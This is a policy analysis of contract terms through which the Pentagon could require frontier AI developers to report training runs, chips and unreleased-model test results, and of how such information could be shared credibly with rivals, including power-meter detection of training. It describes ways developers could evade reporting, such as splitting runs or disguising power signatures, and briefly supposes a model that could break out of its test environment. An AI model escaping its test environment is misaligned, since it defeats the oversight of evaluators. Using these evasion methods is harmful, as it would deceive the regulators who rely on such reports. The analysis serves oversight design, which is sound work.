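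Companies could easily have stayed below these limits. The order defined a cluster as machines in a single data center, so ten sites with 10,000 chips each would not have counted as one, though a large enough run spread across them would still have had to be reported. A run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which the developer could have done with its spare 5% of chip-hours, would also have fallen below the training threshold. The government would mostly have had to rely on the companies' own figures, because the order set up no inspection system like the one Baker and colleagues propose.

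The Biden White House announced in January 2024 that the Commerce Department was using the Defense Production Act to compel the reports. The government may therefore hold some filings from that year, though they would describe chips and models that are now far out of date. Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, before the department had finished its rule on quarterly reports. No federal rule has publicly replaced the order, so the Pentagon's contractors had a clearer duty to report training runs and computing clusters in 2024 than they have now.

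### What developers owe the European Commission

The European Union's AI Act requires any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based, to document how it trained the model. The documentation must include the number of parameters, the training time and the computational resources used for training, for example in FLOP. A company outside the EU must normally appoint a representative there who keeps a copy. Companies have to send the documents to the Commission's AI Office only if it asks for them.

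The duty is stricter for the largest models. If training takes more than 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU AI Act presumes that the model poses "systemic risk", and the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or of learning that it will. Commission guidelines from July 2025 let developers estimate the total either from their chips and running time or from 6 × N × D, where N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens.

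At 40% utilization, the invented developer's chips would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days. Its notice would be due by about day 17 of the 90-day run, and possibly before the run began, because a developer would plan the run before booking 100,000 chips for three months. The Commission could know about the run more than two months before it ended. The leftover run of 1.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, too small for Biden's order, would also require a notice if the developer meant to sell the model in Europe.

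American developers must therefore give the EU more information about training compute than any published rule requires them to give the US government. The same duties apply to Chinese developers that offer models in the EU. Developers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source license are exempt from the documentation duty, unless the model poses systemic risk. The rules for new models took effect in August 2025, and since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine companies that break them.

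Outsiders cannot check how much American and Chinese developers have handed over, because the Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and other confidential information in the filings. The Commission must publish a list of models with systemic risk, but the list need not include compute figures. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act also has a large gap for unreleased models. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes those used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A developer that trained a model only for its own researchers, or that decided to keep it out of Europe, could argue that it did not have to give notice. The model that most worries a rival could be one of these. The documentation also covers one model at a time, so it could not show that a developer had done no larger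 training run.

### What is still missing

The table assumes that Congress passes section 1634 and that companies cooperate with the voluntary arrangements.

| What a rival wants to know | Best source besides a defense deployment | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Chips the developer owns | None in force since the 2023 order ended | The number and location of the chips |
| Chips in use | EU documentation of how much compute went into a model | All other work, including internal use and failed runs |
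| Training runs under way | EU notices for runs above 10²⁵ FLOP | Runs for models that the developer will not sell in Europe |
| Capability of released models | CAISI's tests | Little |
| Capability of unreleased models | Early access, up to 30 days before release | Models that stay in-house, and the time before access starts |
| Security of model weights | Reports under section 1634 | An independent check of what companies report |
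| Incidents | Reports under section 1634 | Incidents at developers with no large defense contract |

The largest gap is in compute. A government could receive every report in the table and still not know how many chips a developer has. The next largest gap is in information about the developer's best unreleased model. Officials may see the model for a month before release or hear about it after an accident, but no published rule entitles them to regular test results from it.

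The existing information is also scattered. Reports under section 1634 would go to the Pentagon, CAISI's results belong to the Commerce Department, summaries about internal use go to California's government, and training compute figures go to the European Union under confidentiality rules. An American official who wanted to reassure China about one developer would have to collect information from four governments or agencies, at least one of which could not freely share it.

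## Which contract terms would give the government the missing information?

The Pentagon could ask for most of the missing information in its own contracts, without waiting for Congress. Six terms would cover the main gaps. Parts of some terms are already in force, while others exist only in bills, foreign law or lapsed rules.

| Term | Nearest duty in force for Pentagon contractors | Nearest proposal or outside rule |
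|---|---|---|
| Notice of large training runs | None | Biden's 2023 order; the EU's two-week notice |
| Declaration of chips owned and rented | None | Biden's 2023 order, for large clusters |
| Test results for the best internal model | Briefings on "frontier AI model performance", for a model the company picks | Section 1634 of the Senate's defense bill, on one reading |
| Evaluator access before internal use | None | Voluntary early access before public release |
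| Records and audit | Access for Congress's auditors under larger agreements | The EU's power to ask for training documents |
| Signed certification | Yearly statements about cybersecurity | 90-day certifications in the Banks-Gillibrand bill |

"None" here means none in the readable text, since redacted passages may contain some. The sample clauses below are invented, and no company has agreed to them.

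Officials can negotiate such terms in other transaction agreements, according to slides from the Department of Defense (2024). They can also add duties after signing, as they did in later versions of the 2025 contracts. OpenAI's disputed document is numbered P00003, which suggests that its agreement was on its third modification by February 2026. If a report is a deliverable with its own payment, the department can withhold that payment when the report doesn't arrive, which is much quicker than suing.

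### The 72-hour rule for cyber incidents

The Department of Defense's *Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting* (2024), clause 252.204-7012 in the Pentagon's procurement rules, already places demanding reporting duties on defense contractors. When a contractor discovers a cyber incident on an unclassified system that holds protected defense information, it must work out what the intruders reached, including other systems on its network, and must report the incident within 72 hours. It must also preserve copies of the affected systems for at least 90 days, in case investigators want them, and give the department whatever else it needs for a forensic analysis.

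The contractor must also copy the clause into every subcontract that involves protected information, even those for commercial products, and subcontractors must do the same with theirs. A subcontractor reports incidents directly to the Pentagon and only has to give the company above it the incident number.

These duties produce no information about training, because they begin with an incident. Procurement clauses also don't automatically apply to other transaction agreements, although a separate regulation imposes the 72-hour deadline on those agreements. Still, a drafter could reuse most of the parts: an event the company will recognize, a short deadline, a duty to keep the evidence, and a requirement that subcontractors accept the same terms.

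### Who has to be bound

Award notices list the legal entities behind the released agreements. The Department of Defense's *Contracts For Jul. 14, 2025* lists Anthropic PBC, Google Public Sector LLC and AIQ Phase LLC, and a separate department notice lists OpenAI Public Sector LLC. AIQ Phase is presumably xAI's signatory, because the CDAO announced four developers that day and the other listed entities belong to the other three. HigherGov's contractor database entry, *AIQ Phase*, lists the firm as a parent company in its own right.

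Only Anthropic signed under its main name. If Google Public Sector promised to report "its" training runs, it could truthfully report none, because another part of Google trains Gemini.

Extending the contract's terms to affiliates would deal with this. An affiliate is usually a company that controls the signatory, is controlled by it, or has the same owner. But a subsidiary can't bind its parent just by signing, so the parent would have to sign as well or guarantee the subsidiary's promises. Otherwise, if the parent refuses to hand over the figures, the department can pursue only the subsidiary, which may own very little.

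The definition also has to account for changes of ownership. By mid-February 2026, seven months after the award, xAI was a wholly owned subsidiary of SpaceX, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX to Compete in Pentagon Contest for Autonomous Drone Tech* (2026). A clause that listed xAI's affiliates as of July 2025 would not have covered SpaceX or any chips it owned.

Cloud providers are harder to cover by contract. Amazon is not an affiliate of a developer that rents its chips. A flow-down clause binds subcontractors, but a provider that rents out chips for commercial training does no work under the Pentagon's contract. The cyber clause would not pass down to the provider either, since the rental involves no defense information. The developer would have to write the duty into its ordinary rental contracts and persuade each provider to accept it.

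The department can approach Microsoft and Amazon Web Services directly, since both have their own agreements for classified networks. CoreWeave, a specialist cloud company that rents chips to OpenAI, was not among the companies whose agreements were announced in May. A provider that reported directly to the department, as subcontractors do after a cyber incident, would not have to show the developer anything about its other customers.

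The duties would also need to outlast the agreement. Otherwise, a developer could wait for its agreement to expire before starting a training run it didn't want to report. The 2025 prototypes had an estimated completion date of July 2026, though HigherGov lists OpenAI's as running to June 2027.

### Notice of large training runs

A notice clause could combine the 72-hour deadline from the cyber rule with the threshold from Biden's order:

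> The Developer will notify the Department at least 14 days before it or an affiliate starts a training run expected to use more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and within 72 hours of learning that a run planned below that amount will exceed it. The notice will give the planned FLOP, the start and end dates, and the number and location of the chips. The Developer will add together all computation that contributes to the same model.

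Without the last sentence, a developer could avoid giving notice by stopping and restarting its training run. The invented developer's 90-day run takes 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP, of which it has used about 0.78 × 10²⁶ after 22.5 days. Suppose it then saves a checkpoint, records the run as finished and starts a new run from the checkpoint, and later does the same twice more. Each of the four runs stays below 10²⁶ FLOP, so none requires a notice, even though the fourth ends with the same model that one long run would have produced.

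If the developer has to add related runs together, the second run's total includes the computation used to produce the checkpoint it starts from. The count therefore starts at 0.78 × 10²⁶ FLOP and passes the threshold on day 29 of the whole effort. A developer that planned all four parts from the start would have to give notice two weeks before day 1. One that honestly planned a single small run, and then decided to continue, would have to give notice within 72 hours of that decision.

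A developer can also split a run into parallel runs. It could train four models at once on different text, then average their weights or join them as components of one larger model. All four would count under the sample clause because they would contribute to the same final model.

Synthetic data, the text that one model writes to train another, is a harder case. By the rule of thumb of 2 FLOP per parameter per token, a model with 1 trillion parameters uses about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to write 10 trillion tokens. A recital in the EU AI Act (an explanatory passage at the front of the law) includes the compute used to generate synthetic data in the training total. But if a new model also inherited the full training compute of every model whose output it had learned from, even small experiments would pass 10²⁶ FLOP, and officials would receive more notices than they could handle. A workable compromise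 might be to count the compute used to write the text and require the developer to name the model that wrote it.

The total should also include training after the main run. Suppose a developer ends its main run at 0.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP and then spends 0.6 × 10²⁶ on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts problems and software rewards its successes. A clause that covered only the main run would require no notice and would miss 40% of the computation. This later training may also have no clear end, as OpenAI's upgrade during the Navier–Stokes work suggests, so the clause could require an updated notice whenever the total grows by, say, another quarter.

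The duty to give notice should not depend on the number of sites. If the hypothetical developer rented 25,000 chips from each of four cloud providers for the 90 days, each provider would see a job of about 0.78 × 10²⁶ FLOP and could not tell that it was a quarter of a larger one. Only the developer could add the four together, so it must give notice even if the providers also report.

Officials could avoid arguments over which runs are related by asking for the total training computation each quarter, across all models. Splitting a run would not lower that total. But a total of 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP could mean one very large model or a hundred small ones, and a rival would worry far more about the large one. The quarterly total therefore works better as a check on the notices than as a replacement for them.

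There would be little paperwork, because the hypothetical developer would need 29 days for each run of 10²⁶ FLOP and so could start at most about a dozen such models a year. The contract would also need to set a date each year for revising the threshold.

### Declaration of chips owned and rented

Even perfect notices would leave out the chips that are idle, serving customers or running small experiments. A second clause could cover those:

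> Within 15 days after each quarter ends, the Developer will list every site where it or an affiliate owned, rented or reserved AI chips during the quarter. For each site it will give the type and number of chips, their owner, and the chip-hours spent on training, on serving customers and on other work.

Existing procurement rules set a modest precedent by requiring companies that bid for defense work to state whether they will supply certain telecommunications equipment, such as Huawei's or ZTE's, and to give details if so. The Department of War's *Class Deviation—Revolutionary Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR) Overhaul Part 40* (2026), a July memo on supply chain rules, lets officials rely on a "does not" answer unless they have an independent reason to question it. That is a weak safeguard for chips, because officials will seldom have independent information about what a private data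 center contains.

The clause requires the developer to report chip-hours because a chip count on the last day of the quarter is easy to evade. If the developer rented 50,000 extra chips for six weeks in the middle of a quarter and then returned them, the end-of-quarter count would not change. At 40% utilization, those chips could perform about 0.73 × 10²⁶ FLOP in six weeks.

Rented chips are also easy to miscount. Suppose the developer owns 60,000 of its 100,000 chips and rents the rest. If every company declares only the chips it owns, the developer appears to have 60,000. If the developer declares all 100,000 and the provider also declares the 40,000 it rents out, officials may count 140,000. They can remove the duplicates if the declarations list the owner and site of each group of chips. The industry working group that OpenAI expected the Pentagon to convene could be a sensible place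 to agree on a common format.

A developer would most likely hide a run in the category of "other work." If it reported 30% of its chip-hours there, officials would learn very little about how it used them. Officials could require an explanation for anything above a set limit, perhaps 5%, but a developer could still hide a substantial run below that limit.

### Test results for the best model in the laboratory

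The 2025 agreements come closest to this term, but they let each company choose which model to discuss. A stricter version would remove the choice:

> Each quarter, the Developer will run the agreed tests on its strongest models, released or not, and report the highest score any of them achieves on each test. It will use settings at least as favorable as those its own staff use, and will describe those settings.

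Asking for the highest score on each test avoids a dispute about which model is "most capable". A company may have one model that is best at mathematics and another that is best at breaking into networks. If the contract required results for only one model, the company could report the mathematics model's results and omit the other's.

Test settings matter as much as the choice of model. A developer could truthfully report a mediocre score after giving its best model one minute per problem and no tools. Testing a single agent would also have badly understated what OpenAI could do with thousands of them on the Navier–Stokes problem. Tests on that scale can cost millions of dollars, so the clause would have to specify who pays. One option is to run most tests cheaply and use large groups of agents on only a few problems each year.

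Two problems would remain. Once models answer nearly every question on a test, better models can't score much higher, so officials would have to keep replacing their tests. A model finished the day after a quarterly report wouldn't appear in the results for three months, and by then it might have helped build its successor. The contract could shorten that wait by requiring an extra report within two weeks whenever a new model beats the last reported scores by an agreed margin.

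### Access before internal use

Results that a company produces itself leave officials dependent on how hard it tried. Government evaluators could do their own testing before the company's staff begin to rely on a model:

> The Developer will give the Department's evaluators access to a new frontier model, on the Developer's premises, at least ten working days before its staff use the model for anything except testing. If the evaluators do not begin within five working days, the Developer may proceed.

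This would let officials see the invented developer's new models about two weeks before internal use began, instead of on day 30 at the earliest under the voluntary framework. They would also see models that the company never intends to sell.

The nearest precedent is the standard inspection clause for fixed-price supply contracts, which lets the government inspect goods while the contractor is still making them. But it covers only goods that the contract calls for, and a developer may never offer its research model to the Pentagon.

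A company could say it is only "testing" a coding model when five hundred of its engineers are writing the company's software with it. The clause could count any work on the company's real products or research as use, whatever the company calls it. The clause also has to cover unfinished models, because staff may start using a checkpoint weeks before a training run ends.

The government might be too slow to test every model, because evaluators with the right skills are scarce. If several developers finished models in the same month, officials might have to let some go untested. The clause alone also wouldn't let officials stop a company from going ahead. If they found on the last day that a model could break out of its test environment, they could only warn the company and their own superiors.

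### Records and audit

Federal law already gives the Comptroller General, who heads Congress's audit office, a right to examine some developers' records. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority of the Department of Defense to carry out certain prototype projects*, a prototype agreement that provides for payments above $5 million must normally let the Comptroller General examine the records of any party and of any other entity that takes part in the work. The wording is broad enough that it might cover training logs, if the company that trained the model counts as taking part.

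It is unclear whether the 2025 agreements exceed the $5 million threshold. Each had a ceiling of $200 million, but the department committed only $1,999,998 to each of the three in the July notice. HigherGov still shows about $2.0 million for OpenAI's, in an entry last modified in March 2026. All four agreements need the audit clause if the threshold applies to the ceiling, but none needed it at those amounts if it applies only to committed money.

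The law exempts a party that has signed no other agreement giving the government audit access in the previous year. AIQ Phase registered with the federal government in July 2025, the month of its award, so it may well qualify for this exemption. The head of the contracting office can also waive the requirement after notifying Congress, and the right ends three years after the final payment.

The Pentagon's own audit rules, set out in the Federal Register (2003), are narrower. They require audit access only for agreements above $5 million that pay a company according to its costs, and only to check those costs or the company's share of them. The requirement would not apply to the 2025 awards because they were for fixed amounts, and the text of the rules at Lexaris defines fixed-price agreements as those whose payments don't depend on the company's financial records. The department proposed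 changes in *Transactions Other Than Contracts, Grants, or Cooperative Agreements for Prototype Projects* (2024), but the eCFR, the government's running edition of federal regulations, still has the old statement of purpose.

Officials can negotiate for more. Training slides from the Public Contracting Institute describe an agency's access to records as often negotiable, and add that some agencies insist on the same access as the Comptroller General. For training runs, they could ask for something like this:

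> The Developer will keep its scheduling logs, power readings, and invoices for chips and rented computing for three years. An independent auditor acceptable to both sides may compare them with the Developer's reports and will tell the Department whether they match.

The independent auditor comes from the 2003 rules, which let a company new to defense work refuse government auditors and use a public accountant instead. The three-year retention period is deliberately longer than the cyber clause's 90 days, which suit an investigation of a single break-in. If a developer deleted its training logs after 90 days, it would start losing the earliest logs of a 90-day run just as the run ended.

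The invoices may be more useful than the logs, which an engineer can edit. Electricity use is also a weak check, because 5,000 hidden chips among 100,000 would add only about 5% to the bill, and an auditor might attribute that to a hot summer. But renting the 50,000 chips for six weeks would cost about $100 million, assuming $2 per chip per hour, and a competent accountant would notice. Checking invoices fails if the bill is paid by someone the clause doesn't cover, such as an investor or a foreign partner.

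### Signed certification

The last term makes someone answerable for the other five:

> After checking with every team that trains models, the executive in charge of training will sign each report and certify that it is complete and accurate and that no other run passed the threshold.

Defense contractors already sign statements like this about cybersecurity. According to JD Supra's *DoD Reorganizes Cybersecurity Clauses in Follow up to FAR ‘Overhaul’*, even contractors at the lowest level of the Pentagon's certification program had to file a yearly affirmation that they complied. The Department of War has since moved further toward relying on companies' own statements. In the July memo, it suspended the program's next phase, which would have required outside assessments for many contractors, and let officials ask for self-assessments.

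General law penalizes false statements and claims made to the government. Anyone who knowingly and willfully makes a materially false statement to a federal agency can be imprisoned for up to five years. Under the False Claims Act, a company that knowingly submits a false claim for payment owes three times the government's loss, plus a penalty for each claim. The rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million in 2022 to settle allegations that it had misrepresented its compliance with cybersecurity requirements.

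That amount would hardly deter a large developer. Triple damages on the $2 million committed to one of the 2025 agreements would be $6 million. At $2 a chip-hour, the invented developer's 90-day run costs $432 million, so the damages would add about 1.4% to the cost of a concealed run. A court would also ask whether the false statement mattered to the decision to pay. If officials had kept paying after they learned of an error, the company would argue that the error clearly hadn't mattered to them.

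The threat of prison is more serious, but only for someone who knows the report is false. The head of a public-sector subsidiary who had never heard of the run could sign a false report in good faith. The sample clause therefore requires the executive in charge of training, who cannot easily plead ignorance, to ask each team and then sign. Vague definitions would still provide a defense. If the contract did not define when the parts of a split run count as one run, an executive who left out the second, third and fourth parts could say that each was a separate run.

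### Does this reach beyond what the Pentagon buys?

A developer could fairly object that the Pentagon is buying the use of a finished model, while these terms cover the whole company. For an initial $2 million, officials would learn about training runs that cost hundreds of millions. In ordinary negotiated contracts, the U.S. Code gives auditors access only to records that "directly pertain to" the contract. A developer that refused military work would not have to disclose anything, so the terms would burden only the companies that cooperate.

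The department heard a milder version of this when it wrote its audit rules. All five written commenters warned that the policy would discourage companies new to defense work, and some wanted it withdrawn because no statute required it. The department kept the policy but raised the mandatory threshold to $5 million and allowed the independent accountants. It expected the new threshold to exempt 78% of the cost-based agreements while still covering 89% of the money. A reporting clause for AI could similarly apply only to developers with very large training runs.

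Defense contracts already depend on what a company does outside the contract. Since a 2018 law, agencies may not contract with a company that uses Huawei or ZTE equipment as a substantial part of any system, even one unrelated to government work. Another law, which the July memo puts into effect, bars the department from contracting with a company that has hired a lobbyist who represents a listed Chinese military company. The ban also covers the hiring company's parent and subsidiaries. Both bans are limited as precedents because Congress imposed them by statute, and they forbid certain conduct but don't require regular reports on a company's most valuable secrets. A court also temporarily exempted Alibaba from the lobbying ban in July 2026.

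A better reply is that the companies have already promised in their agreements to help the department foresee the risks of coming models. The Pentagon is therefore already buying information about future models, and notice of a coming training run or a score for an unreleased model is a more exact version of it. Officials could also list each report as a separate item with its own price. A company could then decline to sell the information, but it could hardly complain that the government was taking it without paying.

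This reply works well for training notices and test results. It is weaker for the declaration of chips, because much of the declaration concerns customers outside defense. It is weakest for access before internal use, because the company's own researchers would have to wait two weeks to use a model that the company might never offer the Pentagon.

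## Which terms would let a government share the information in a form a rival could believe?

Even if every developer accepted those terms and the Pentagon received all the notices, chip lists and test scores on time, Beijing would know no more than before. American officials might not be free to share what the companies had told them, and Chinese officials might not believe what they were told. A contract can settle most of the question of permission in advance, but making the information believable requires measuring equipment at data centers, which researchers have only begun to test.

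### What officials may pass on

The Pentagon's procurement rules, the DFARS, normally give the government only "limited rights" in technical data about something a company developed at its own expense. Under DFARS's *Rights in Technical Data* (2025), officials may use such data within the government but need the company's written permission to release it outside. As an exception, they may give the data to foreign governments for "evaluational or informational purposes" when that serves US interests, as long as they leave out detailed manufacturing information, notify the company and bar the recipient from passing the data on.

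This exception suits an ally considering buying a missile. The DFARS also requires the foreign recipient to accept the terms of a non-disclosure agreement, which an American company could hardly enforce against the Chinese government. The exception probably doesn't cover frontier models, because they are commercial products. For commercial products, DFARS's *Rights in technical data* keeps the data inside the government unless the company agrees in writing. It makes exceptions for emergency repairs and support contractors, but none for foreign governments.

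Some of what a rival wants may fall outside these rules. "Technical data" excludes financial, administrative and management information, and a list of data centers or a training schedule might count as management information. Test results could be easier to share. For noncommercial products, the government gets unlimited rights in test data that the contract required the company to produce. The department could negotiate a similar right to AI test scores in an other transaction agreement, though a company could also negotiate terms that deny it that right.

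Section 1905 of the federal criminal code restricts federal employees from disclosing information about a company's trade secrets, processes, operations and confidential statistics. An employee who breaks this law faces a fine, up to a year in prison or both, and loses the job. The offense covers only disclosures "not authorized by law", as reprinted in NASA's *Disclosure of Confidential Information*. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that an agency's regulation provides this authorization only if Congress gave the agency the power to issue the regulation. An informal understanding between American and Chinese officials would presumably not be enough. The company's written consent would be much safer, and Congress could remove any doubt by authorizing the exchange in a statute.

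Classification is different because the government imposes it and can lift it. President Obama's 2009 executive order lets officials classify information the government controls, even if a company produced it, if its release could damage national security. They can also classify a collection of facts that are harmless separately. A list of every American developer's chips and training runs might well qualify, so the companies' consent would not be enough to share it. Officials would need to decide which version to leave unclassified, preferably before the first report arrived.

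### What a release clause has to settle

An invented release clause might read:

> The Department may give the items in Annex B to the recipients in Annex A, at the level of detail Annex B states, starting 30 days after it receives the items. It will show the Developer each release ten working days in advance. The Developer may object only that the release is inaccurate or goes beyond Annex B, and a named official will decide any objection before the release date. The Developer consents to these releases for the purposes of 18 U.S.C. 1905.

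Some agencies already list foreign governments as permitted recipients. *Basic rights in data clause*, in the Environmental Protection Agency's procurement rules, requires officials to include release to a foreign government "as the interests of the United States Government may require". That wording lets the government decide each time. A frontier developer would probably insist on annexes, since it has far more to lose than the average EPA contractor.

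The list of items should have a separate entry for each fact, even when several arrive together. A company might agree to release the planned FLOP and dates from a training notice, but not the location of the chips.

Naming "China" as the recipient is too vague, because that could mean a diplomat, an intelligence service or a competing developer. The clause could instead name one office and forbid it to share the information with Chinese companies. The US government could not enforce that ban, so a developer should assume that its competitors will read whatever the Chinese government receives.

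Officials could protect individual companies by releasing only a national total. This works with eight companies but not with two, because each of the two could subtract its own figure from the total and learn the other's. A total is less useful to a rival state that fears one particular developer.

A company's right to object is likely to be the hardest term to negotiate. A company that could veto any release might do so in the quarter when it started an unusually large run, and the missing entry would alarm the rival more than the figure would have. But without any right to object, the company couldn't stop officials from accidentally releasing an error or a secret. The sample clause therefore limits the grounds for objecting and the time allowed. Everyone whose secrets are in the report also has to consent. A developer that rents chips can't waive a cloud provider's rights, so the provider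 would have to sign too.

### A nuclear precedent

The Pentagon has had a related clause since January 2009. Under an agreement called the Additional Protocol, the United States declares a wide range of public and private nuclear activities to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and may have to let its inspectors check them. Companies report to the Commerce Department or the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. DFARS's *Requirement for Contractor to Notify DoD if the Contractors Activities are Subject* (2009), clause 252.204-7010, requires a defense contractor that has to report to notify the Pentagon immediately too. The contractor must state where its defense work is relative to the declared activity and whether inspectors could learn about that work during a visit.

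The Pentagon's program manager then either assesses whether and how inspectors can visit safely, or justifies in writing why they should be kept out. The Department of Defense's *Defense Federal Acquisition Regulation Supplement; U.S.-International Atomic Energy Agency Additional Protocol* (2009), the rule that created the clause, explains that the United States may "unilaterally" exclude activities "with direct national security significance" from inspection. The contractor must refuse inspectors entry if the department excludes a site, and must control what they see if it doesn't.

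The clause therefore supports both reporting and withholding, but mainly withholding. Contractors would have to report to the civilian agencies even without it. The clause adds a warning to the Pentagon, in time for it to protect its secrets. According to a 2024 Federal Register notice, the purpose is to protect information and activities "with national security significance", and contractors will send an estimated ten or so notifications a year and spend an hour on each.

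Several parts of the clause would work for AI. The contractor must pass the clause down to subcontractors whose work the protocol covers. The contractor must not delay its civilian report while waiting for the Pentagon to reply, so the military can't hold up a declaration by ignoring the notice. Declarations also go through civilian agencies, which a rival might find easier to deal with than a defense ministry.

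The national security exclusion is harder to copy for AI. The United States openly has nuclear weapons, and IAEA inspections there aren't meant to check whether it does, so closing a few sites doesn't defeat their purpose. But a rival asking about AI wants to know about the work that matters to national security. If Washington could exclude any training run it considered important to security, it could exclude every run that Beijing worried about.

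An AI clause could limit the exclusion by size. Suppose the exclusion covered only the invented developer's 2,000 chips that serve the classified network. At 40% utilization, those chips would need about four years to complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP. A rival could accept not knowing what the chips were used for, provided it could confirm there were only 2,000.

### When checking exposes too much

Washington would have good reasons to exclude some sites. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that states usually fail to limit their weapons because the openness needed to catch cheating also reveals military weaknesses.

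In their model, one state could secretly arm and another watches it. Leaving out a small discount for delay, the first state will keep an agreement only if

(λ + τ × (1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

where λ is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, τ is the chance that monitoring detects it, G is the gain from success and k is the cost of trying. S is what the two sides save by avoiding an arms race or war, and so the most that the watching state can offer as a reward. The cheater loses this reward if monitoring catches it or if it succeeds, because success becomes public.

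Suppose G is 50, k is 1 and S is 15. If arming has a 20% chance of success in each period, monitoring must detect it at least half the time. If the chance is 10%, a detection rate of about 19% is enough. An agreement about a technology that develops as fast as AI would therefore need closer monitoring than one about battleships.

The same monitoring could also help the watching state win a conflict. If the monitored state opened up too much, the watching state would do better to use what it had learned to attack or race ahead than to keep the agreement. A deal is possible only if the monitored state can safely be open enough to deter cheating. Coe and Vaynman find that without this security risk, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat, because the monitored state could open up further.

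Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which took years to build and were easy for spies to count. They could not agree on limits for armies and air forces, which would have required inspections. Britain's Admiralty objected that inspectors would discover how low its stocks of war material were. In the 1990s, Iraq obstructed inspections of Saddam Hussein's palaces and security service even after it had given up its banned weapons programs. The inspections could have helped the United States overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated the inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons.

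In the 1980s, the United States proposed "anytime, anywhere" inspections to verify a ban on intermediate-range missiles, then realized that it could not accept Soviet inspectors on the same terms. The final treaty used a narrower method, a sensor at a missile factory that showed whether a missile leaving it was of the banned type without revealing technical details of the permitted ones.

Coe and Vaynman chose these cases, and some other scholars put more weight on domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic hawks object mainly because neither side will allow enough inspection to satisfy them. The Iraqi case is strong evidence for the trade-off, because captured recordings show Saddam's officials discussing the danger that inspections posed to the regime.

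Coe and Vaynman identify two factors that make the trade-off worse, though they do not discuss AI. The first is how closely the restricted activity resembles ordinary civilian work, a problem that Vaynman and Volpe (2023) examine for military technology in general in *Dual Use Deception*. The resemblance is close in AI, since the same chips can train a chatbot or a cyberweapon. The second is how many unrelated secrets inspectors would find nearby, which makes a commercial data center a better place to inspect than a military base. A developer loses some of that advantage if it runs classified work in the same buildings, so a defense contract can make a company's sites harder to open to inspectors. Running the classified work in separate buildings would help.

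### Exact values, ranges and yes-or-no answers

Officials can reduce what a release exposes by giving less detail, as the missile sensor did. Suppose Washington reported that the invented developer had used 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP over 90 days on 100,000 chips. Everyone knows the chips' peak speed, so a Chinese engineer could work out the utilization:

3.1 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 7.8 × 10⁶ × 10⁵) ≈ 40%

The developer never reported this number, which is valuable because it shows how well the company's engineers keep 100,000 chips busy. Coe and Vaynman warn that voluntary reports can allow unintended inferences like this.

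If Washington instead reported 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP, two to four months, and 50,000 to 150,000 chips, the utilization could be anything from about 6% to 100%, so the engineer would learn nothing useful about it. But the rival would also have less to check. If its own intelligence found 140,000 chips, that would disprove an exact declaration of 100,000 but not the range.

| Form | Example | What it gives away | What could prove it false |
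|---|---|---|---|
| Exact value | 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days on 100,000 chips | Utilization and the pace of development | Any reliable figure that differs |
| Range | 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ FLOP | The rough size of the run | Evidence of a much larger or smaller run |
| Yes or no | No run above 10²⁷ FLOP | Little, until the answer changes | Evidence of a run above the limit |

A yes-or-no answer reveals most when it changes. If the developer answers "no" in March and "yes" in June, the rival learns roughly when the developer passed the threshold. The rival could also estimate the compute used by asking about many thresholds. If it knew that a training run was between 10²⁵ and 10²⁷ FLOP, five well-chosen questions would narrow the figure to within about 15%. The release clause therefore has to fix the thresholds in advance.

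The best form depends on the information being shared. A yes-or-no answer suits test scores for unreleased models, because it can confirm that no model has passed a dangerous level without showing who is ahead in a close race. For the security of model weights, officials could state whether every developer had met an agreed standard, without naming any that had not. Ranges suit chip numbers, which a rival can partly estimate. Officials could share descriptions of how people supervise internal AI systems almost in full.

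Baker and colleagues propose pass-or-fail checks. The rival would see no figures, but it would have to trust the inspectors or their instruments.

### Detecting training from a building's power supply

Beijing has little reason to take Washington's word for the information it shares. A signed certification exposes an American executive to prosecution by the US government, which won't reassure a rival that distrusts that government. A contract could instead require developers to accept meters they do not control in their data centers. In an April survey, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, Ansari (2026) noted that no published study had measured how often power monitoring mistakes other work for training. Two studies this autumn began to provide figures.

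In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together, pause to exchange results and start again about once a second, so the power they draw rises and falls in a regular cycle. Inference has no such cycle because requests arrive and finish at different times. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) tested whether a meter on the power supply to a building or a rack of servers could detect the training cycle.

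The study had no recordings from a real data center, so it used simulated ones, each five minutes long. In half of them, a large training run accounted for nine-tenths of the peak power, with several small training jobs in the background. In the other half, inference replaced the large run. The study's program split each recording into short overlapping pieces, measured the strength of each frequency, and searched for a strong frequency that drifted only slowly. The method comes from sonar and from searches for gravitational waves.

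They set the alarm to go off on 1% of the recordings without the large run. At that setting, it detected at least 96% of the training runs that the operator was not trying to hide, and all of those whose rhythm drifted only moderately. A simpler test for a fixed frequency detected 98% of perfectly steady runs but only 23% of those with moderate drift. The meter needs to take at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. With one-second averages, detection fell to 32% because each reading averaged over a whole cycle.

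A 1% false-alarm rate for five-minute recordings would mean about three false alarms a day at each site. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results over a day, which gave 3 false alarms in 2,000 simulated days of permitted work. They applied the same daily test to operators who tried to hide their training. The most effective disguise they found went undetected in 13% of day-long runs, and in nearly all of those cases longer observation would not have helped. But in small-scale training, using this disguise took 93% more compute to reach the same result. If that held at frontier scale, the invented developer's 90-day run would take 174 days.

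The simulation of training is based on published measurements, but Kimpson and colleagues had to build their own model of inference and have not compared it with a real facility. Some permitted work, such as running a model through a large batch of test questions, may also have a regular repeating pattern and set off the alarm.

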